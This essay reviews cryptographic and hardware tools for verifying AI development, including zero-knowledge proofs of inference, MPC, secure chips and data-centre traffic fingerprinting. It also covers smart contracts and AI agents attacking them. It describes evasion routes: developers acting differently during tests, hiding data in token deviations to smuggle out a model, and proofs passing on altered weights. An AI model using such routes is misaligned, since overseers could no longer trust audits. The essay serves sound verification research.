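At a deposit of 60, an honest state expects to lose 6, so it should sign only if the treaty is worth more than that. If the chance of a wrongful conviction rose to 0.3, the deposit would have to exceed 100, and an honest state would expect to lose 30. The code automates the payment, but someone must still judge whether a state has cheated, so improving inspection would help such a treaty more than improving the code. The states that judge should not receive the forfeited money, since they would then profit from a guilty verdict.

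The deposit's currency also matters, because Bitcoin often doubles or halves in value within a year. If a deposit of 60 halved in value, a cheat could expect to gain 12 and an honest state would expect to lose 3. A stablecoin, a cryptocurrency tied to an asset such as the dollar, would avoid these swings, but it usually needs a trusted third party to hold the asset.

Garfinkel thinks states are unlikely to use smart contracts with each other because the contracts would have to be exceptionally reliable. If states ever did, he thinks this would probably be the most consequential use of smart contracts.

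### Speed, security and regulation

When Garfinkel published his paper, Bitcoin and Ethereum could handle about a dozen transactions per second, while Visa could handle tens of thousands. Every node had to process every transaction, so adding computers did not speed up the system. Even checking who had won a game of chess came close to Ethereum's limit. These limits rule out a blockchain version of Facebook, but they are a weak objection to treaty deposits, which need only a few transactions a year.

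Optimists expected Ethereum to become tens of thousands of times faster. Its developers have since relied mainly on rollups, in which outside computers process transactions in batches and post the results to the main chain, sometimes with a zk-SNARK to show that the results are correct. In 2025 rollups together handled a few hundred transactions per second, compared with fewer than 30 on Ethereum itself. Most rollups relied on one company to put transactions in order, so users gave up some independence for speed.

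Security is a more serious concern for treaties. In 2021 four groups of miners controlled more than half of Bitcoin's computing power. Researchers had also described a strategy that might let colluding miners with only a quarter of that power gain a majority. Miners would lose money if an attack crashed the currency, but a government that wanted to wreck the system might accept the loss. Garfinkel estimates that repeatedly disrupting Bitcoin would probably cost billions of dollars, which a large state could afford.

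Garfinkel thought proof of stake was more promising than proof of work, but unproven. If an attacker gains control, honest users can continue from an earlier point in the log and cancel the attacker's deposit. Ethereum switched to proof of stake in September 2022, which cut its electricity use by more than 99%. Control was still concentrated in 2023, when a single service, Lido, handled almost a third of all deposits. A third is enough to stop the network from finalising new blocks. For treaties, Garfinkel also suggested a consortium blockchain run by several countries, which would avoid anonymous miners but require each country to trust a majority of the group.

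Regulators find it hard to stop a permissionless blockchain, so they usually target the businesses that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. When a consortium runs the blockchain, regulators can act directly against its members. In 2019 Facebook announced a digital currency, first called Libra and later Diem. A consortium was to run it so that users would not have to trust Facebook. Garfinkel called it arguably the most high-profile use of a consortium blockchain yet. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal left within months under political pressure, US regulators remained opposed, and in January 2022 the consortium sold the project's assets without having launched the currency.

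### Contracts that cannot foresee everything

Ordinary contracts leave gaps that people fill later through negotiation, custom or a judge's common sense, but a smart contract has to specify in advance what happens in every case. Many economists think firms exist largely because contracts this complete are impractical. Employees do not, for example, draw up an agreement for every email they send. Garfinkel therefore expects successful DAOs to rely mostly on informal norms, as Moloch DAO does for everything except enforcing votes.

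Garfinkel's main cautionary example is "the DAO", a venture capital fund that raised about $150 million on Ethereum in 2016. Investors were to vote on which projects to finance, and the code would pay out the money and distribute any profits. The code also let investors withdraw, but it sent the money before it reduced their balance. In June, an attacker used a program that responded to each payment by requesting another before the balance changed, so the code kept paying. The attacker took about 3.6 million units of Ethereum's currency, roughly a third of the funds, though Garfinkel writes in one place that it was the majority.

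He leaves out what happened next. The code kept the stolen money in a holding account for several weeks, and in July most of Ethereum's users adopted new software that returned it to the investors. A minority, who objected that nobody should overrule the code, kept the original chain running as Ethereum Classic. The investors recovered their money because people could still overrule the contract. A state that had lost a treaty deposit would have strong reason to press for a similar reversal.

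Many smart contract developers now build in a way to change their code, although Garfinkel says that smart contracts cannot be modified. Users send requests to a fixed contract, which passes them to a second one that the developers can replace. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, found this design in 153 of 541 contracts that attackers had robbed. This design allows repairs, but users must trust whoever can replace the code.

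AI has made flaws easier to find. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues reported that AI models had successfully attacked, in simulation, 207 of 405 contracts that real thieves had robbed. The models succeeded on 19 of the 34 contracts robbed after their training data ended. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the best agent scored 43.7% at attacking contracts but 23.4% at repairing them.

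Defenders can use the same models. In *AI Smart Contract Audit*, Mansouri compared AI agents with earlier human audits by his own firm, which sells such audits. In six of the audits, the typical agent found 45% of the serious flaws the humans had found, up from 23% in June 2026. Across all eight projects he studied, the agents also found 16 serious flaws that the humans had missed. But an auditor has to look for every flaw, because an attacker needs only one.

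Even a flawless smart contract has to compete with the institutions people already use. Buterin himself observes that money in a bank is safe, at least in the developed world. Many people tell pollsters they distrust banks and governments, but Garfinkel suspects they would trust a complicated new technology even less. The argument that existing institutions are good enough is strong for everyday payments and weakest for agreements between hostile states, which have no adequate institution to rely on. However, a faulty contract would also do the most damage between such states.

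### Safe contracts and safe AI

In his appendix, Garfinkel likens designing smart contracts to designing AI systems. Either kind of system may work well in the situations its designers considered but do harm in one they had not considered. He compares the collapse of the DAO to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading contributed to a sudden trillion-dollar fall in the stock market. Buterin argued in 2016 that researchers in the two fields should talk to each other more.

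Garfinkel thinks the comparison has limits because smart contracts are far simpler than the AI systems that most concern safety researchers. Blockchains can barely judge a game of chess, so they cannot run an advanced AI system. Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that a contract has a well-defined property, such as never paying out more than it holds, but they cannot prove that all its decisions will agree with common sense. Smart contract design and AI safety share this harder problem.

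Smart contracts and AI could be linked more directly if contracts paid outside computers to run AI systems. Such a system would likely keep running for as long as the contract did, and the contract might be impossible to cancel. Garfinkel also mentions that smart contracts might one day help enforce international agreements about AI, but he thinks this is probably not very likely, for the same reasons he doubts treaty deposits.

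## What decides whether these tools can help govern AI

Any agreement about AI, whether between rival states or between a company and its regulator, needs evidence of what the developer did. Garfinkel suggested that cryptography might help provide this evidence without exposing too much sensitive information. This depends on how much overhead the protection adds, whether it can cover undeclared computing, whether secure chips or human inspectors would work well enough instead, and whether the cryptography will remain secure.

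### Computing on data that stays secret

In 2021 Garfinkel estimated that fully homomorphic encryption increases the computation required by a factor of very roughly a billion, and that training a deep learning system under secure multiparty computation (MPC) increases it by a factor of about a thousand. He noted that computing power had historically grown about a hundredfold per decade. At that pace, faster hardware would take 45 years to offset the first overhead and 15 years to offset the second.

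Better methods now let homomorphic encryption handle computations well beyond the extremely simple ones Garfinkel thought it was limited to. *Cerium* (2025) describes software that runs Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (words or parts of words). That test stopped at the first token of the answer. *Cachemir* (2026) presents a method for generating further text with the same model under encryption, on a server with one graphics processor. But *TurboFHE* (2026) still describes running a trained model under encryption as needing a lot of computation and memory.

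MPC is also slow on language models. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to check AI services, an older three-server system called PUMA took about five minutes per token with a 7-billion-parameter model. A later system, Priveri, took 22.1 seconds per token with a model of the same size, according to *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025). If a model of that size takes 30 milliseconds per token without MPC, PUMA is about 10,000 times slower and Priveri about 700 times slower. *Federated Inference* (2026) measured slowdowns of only 50 to 200 times, but it tested small networks on a single laptop, with no messages to send between computers. MPC is still getting faster. On BERT-large, a much smaller language model, *FuseFSS* (2026) cut the running time by about a quarter compared with the best earlier system of its kind.

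This is too slow for an everyday chatbot, but an inspector might accept the delay. At Priveri's speed, a thousand test questions with 50-token answers would take about 13 days. The leading models are many times larger, so we would need timings at that size to know whether even occasional private tests are practical.

### Proving what a model did

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer runs the model on readable data and then proves that the result was computed correctly. The extra computation comes from making the proof, so it isn't directly comparable to the extra computation needed to run a model on hidden data.

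Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* why proving is slow. AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proving uses arithmetic modulo a large prime, often with numbers about 256 bits long. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. One step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) needs about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total for a 7-billion-parameter model, which the software has to process one layer at a time. The prover must then commit to much of this data.

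Much of the work consists of proving that long sums are correct, because every entry in a product of two matrices is a sum, and language models consist largely of such products. The standard method is the sumcheck protocol:

1. The prover writes the terms as values of a polynomial *g* in *n* variables, each of which is 0 or 1, and claims that all 2^*n* values add up to *c*.
2. The prover leaves the first variable open as *X*, adds up *g* over all settings of the others, and sends the resulting short polynomial *s*(*X*).
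3. The verifier checks that *s*(0) + *s*(1) = *c* and picks a random number *r*. The prover now has to show that the sum with the first variable fixed at *r* equals *s*(*r*). This sum has half as many terms.
4. After *n* rounds a single value of *g* remains, which the verifier checks against the prover's commitments.

If *g* has degree at most *d* in each variable and the prime is *p*, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most *dn*/*p*. A sum of about 8 million terms takes only 23 rounds, so the verifier has little to do, but the prover has to work through all the terms.

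The developers of zkLLM, a leading proof system, reported 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The developers of another system reported that proving a fine-tuning step took about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Xia and colleagues ran both systems on 7-billion-parameter models and found these overheads:

| What the proof covers | Input length | Proving time | Times the plain computation |
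|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of a pass | 1,024 tokens | 34 seconds | 341 |
| One layer of a pass | 2,048 tokens | 48 seconds | 249 |
| One fine-tuning step | 64 tokens | 38 seconds | 5,000 |
| One fine-tuning step | 2,048 tokens | 253 seconds | 11,100 |

At 48 seconds per layer, a full pass through all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes, almost twice the time reported for the larger model, though on different hardware and a different software version. Other systems may be much faster. The company Attestable reports proving 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one processor, about twenty times zkLLM's speed per token. Xia and colleagues did not test that system, but they call for shared benchmarks with the same models and input lengths, which would show how much proving times have fallen.

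Proofs for larger models are possible in principle. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes a framework for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The framework cuts each matrix into segments, proves each segment separately and merges the results into one proof, whose size does not grow with the model.

Developers could also save work by committing to their intermediate results as they go and proving only a random sample later. Xia and colleagues cite a related system that re-runs the sampled parts on secure chips instead of proving them, and slows training by 11% to 36%. They also warn that a provider could choose parameters that make a nominally large model do the work of a small one; the proof would still pass, because the provider did run the declared model.

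### A test that the developer cannot prepare for

Proving a whole training run is far more expensive. A system called Kaizen needs 882 seconds for each training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, therefore prove only how well the finished model does on a test:

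1. The auditor chooses a measure and the range of results that would count as a pass.
2. The trainer commits to the model's weights, another name for its parameters.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts and send them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on the texts and reports the result, *v*.
5. The trainer proves, layer by layer from the output back to the input, that the committed weights produce *v* on these texts.
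6. The auditor checks the proof and accepts if *v* falls within the range.

Because the commitment comes before the test, the trainer cannot adjust the model to suit the questions. The usual measure is the loss, −Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ), which falls as the model assigns more probability to each token that actually comes next. An auditor could instead measure how the model handles harmful requests, or compare its performance on two groups of people.

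For a 512-token test, Liang and colleagues estimate a proving time of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. They calculated these totals by adding up separate benchmarks of the main operations on synthetic data, rather than by timing a complete proof. The totals also leave out the commitment to the weights, which takes a little over two minutes per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model, but the trainer has to do this only once.

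An accepted proof does not reveal the data, method or computing power behind the model, so it cannot show that a developer respected a limit on training. It also concerns a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, and a separate check would have to link that copy to the model customers use. A good result also does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Scaramuzza and colleagues note that Volkswagen programmed its cars to behave differently during emissions tests, and warn that AI developers could do the same. They still consider full zero-knowledge proofs the right tool for audits on demand, where methods that need less computation cannot match the proofs' guarantees.

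### Computing that nobody declares

A developer could pass every such test and train another model in secret. As Garfinkel warned, it is much harder to prove that something does not exist than that it does. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, address part of the problem. They propose recording all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that its operator cannot secretly send out the results of undeclared work:

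1. Every cable that connects the data centre to the outside world runs through a gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet's header where the operator could hide a message. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
3. The gateway hashes the contents of the packets and sends only the hashes to the inspecting side. The operator keeps the contents.
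4. The inspectors later pick some of the hashes. For each one, the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the declared work and checks that it produces the same hash. The inspectors never see the data.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre and contain no processor, let each side check what the other's devices send. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two.

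The inspectors need to check only a small sample. If a share *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks will find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 3,200 checks, they would have a 96% chance of detecting an operator who misreports one record in a thousand. Each hash should cover at least ten tokens, because an inspector could identify a shorter output by hashing all the likely outputs.

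Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 processors would have to store about 1.3 billion gigabytes a year. The disks would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Re-running a model does not always give the same tokens, because of rounding differences, so the check has to tolerate small deviations. An operator could use these deviations to hide about 0.1 bits of data per token. With 200,000 processors each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that comes to 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly reproducible answers would close this leak, and Cankaya and colleagues point to recent software from DeepSeek that produces them at scale.

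The proposal is still a design, though its authors think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. It relies on the monitored cables being the only way out of the data centre, which someone would have to confirm by physical inspection. It does not stop an operator from doing secret work inside. Testing a prototype against determined attacks would show whether the idea works at declared sites. The proposal does not cover undeclared sites, which intelligence agencies, inspectors and people who track AI chip sales would have to find.

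### Secure chips and resident inspectors

A secure chip can do some of the same work with almost no extra computation. It runs a program in a sealed-off area and signs a statement of which program ran, a step called attestation. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), hardware attestation added 0.07% to 0.13% to the computing for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, not counting a one-time measurement that took about a minute.

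However, both sides have to trust the chip. Wang points out that secure chips rely on proprietary hardware, have limited memory, and can leak secrets through side effects of their operation. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to verify chip manufacturing, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Nobody can repair a hidden flaw from manufacturing once the chip is in use. A regulator who trusts the manufacturer may find secure chips good enough, but two rival states probably would not.

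AI companies can also give outside evaluators inside access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

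Unlike a cryptographic proof, resident inspectors can follow up a suspicion, question staff and judge whether a test measures the right thing. But they see the secrets that cryptography would hide, and the public has to trust both their judgement and the company's redactions. Their published reports will be the best evidence of how well inspection works, especially if they include findings that a company would have preferred to keep private.

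The two approaches can also support each other. For example, if a company cryptographically committed to its training records as it created them, it could not alter them unnoticed before an inspector arrived. This would require only hashes, which take little compute.

In a 2025 white paper on "advanced cryptography", which includes homomorphic encryption, zero-knowledge proofs and MPC, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to "start with a clear articulation of the problem" and let it guide the solution, instead of picking a technique and looking for a use. The security expert Bruce Schneier highlighted this advice in *NCSC Guidance on "Advanced Cryptography"*. By this standard, a company that already lets evaluators see its models may need little new cryptography. The case for it is much stronger between states that would not admit each other's inspectors or trust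 each other's chips.

### Whether the cryptography will hold

AI has begun to find weaknesses in cryptography. In November 2026, as the news site Digg reported, Google DeepMind announced that AI agents guided by human experts had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an outdated version of the public-key scheme. One lets attackers get around older protections for digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking keys in bulk. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. The companies had told the US government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks.

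The DeepMind findings concern RSA, which the AI proof systems described above do not rely on. If someone broke one of the newer tools, the damage would depend on which guarantee failed. In zkLLMPoT, the commitment hides the weights no matter how much computing power an attacker has, but it prevents a trainer from swapping the weights afterwards only if the discrete logarithm problem is hard to solve. Anyone who solved that problem could forge new proofs but could not extract the weights from old commitments. Encrypted data is more exposed, because an adversary can store it now and decrypt it once a method exists.

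Quantum computers will make some cryptographic schemes insecure, an obstacle Garfinkel mentions but does not discuss. They could break proofs that rely on the discrete logarithm problem being hard, but proofs based on hash functions would probably remain secure. Xia and colleagues tried both kinds on one block of a language model. The hash-based proof was about seven times larger, at 6.6 megabytes, but took a third less time to make. The comparison is rough because the two versions also used different arithmetic, but it suggests that switching would be practical for developers. An agreement meant to last for decades should allow for such a switch.

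Programming mistakes, such as skipping the last step of setup as the two services did, are a more immediate danger. Xia and colleagues found that a revised version of zkLLM's code did not tie the proof to the weights' values, so a proof still passed after someone changed the weights. An auditor using that code could have certified the wrong model. Machine-checked proofs that the software follows the protocol would rule out many such mistakes, but confidence in the underlying mathematics can come only from years of failed attacks, including attacks by AI.
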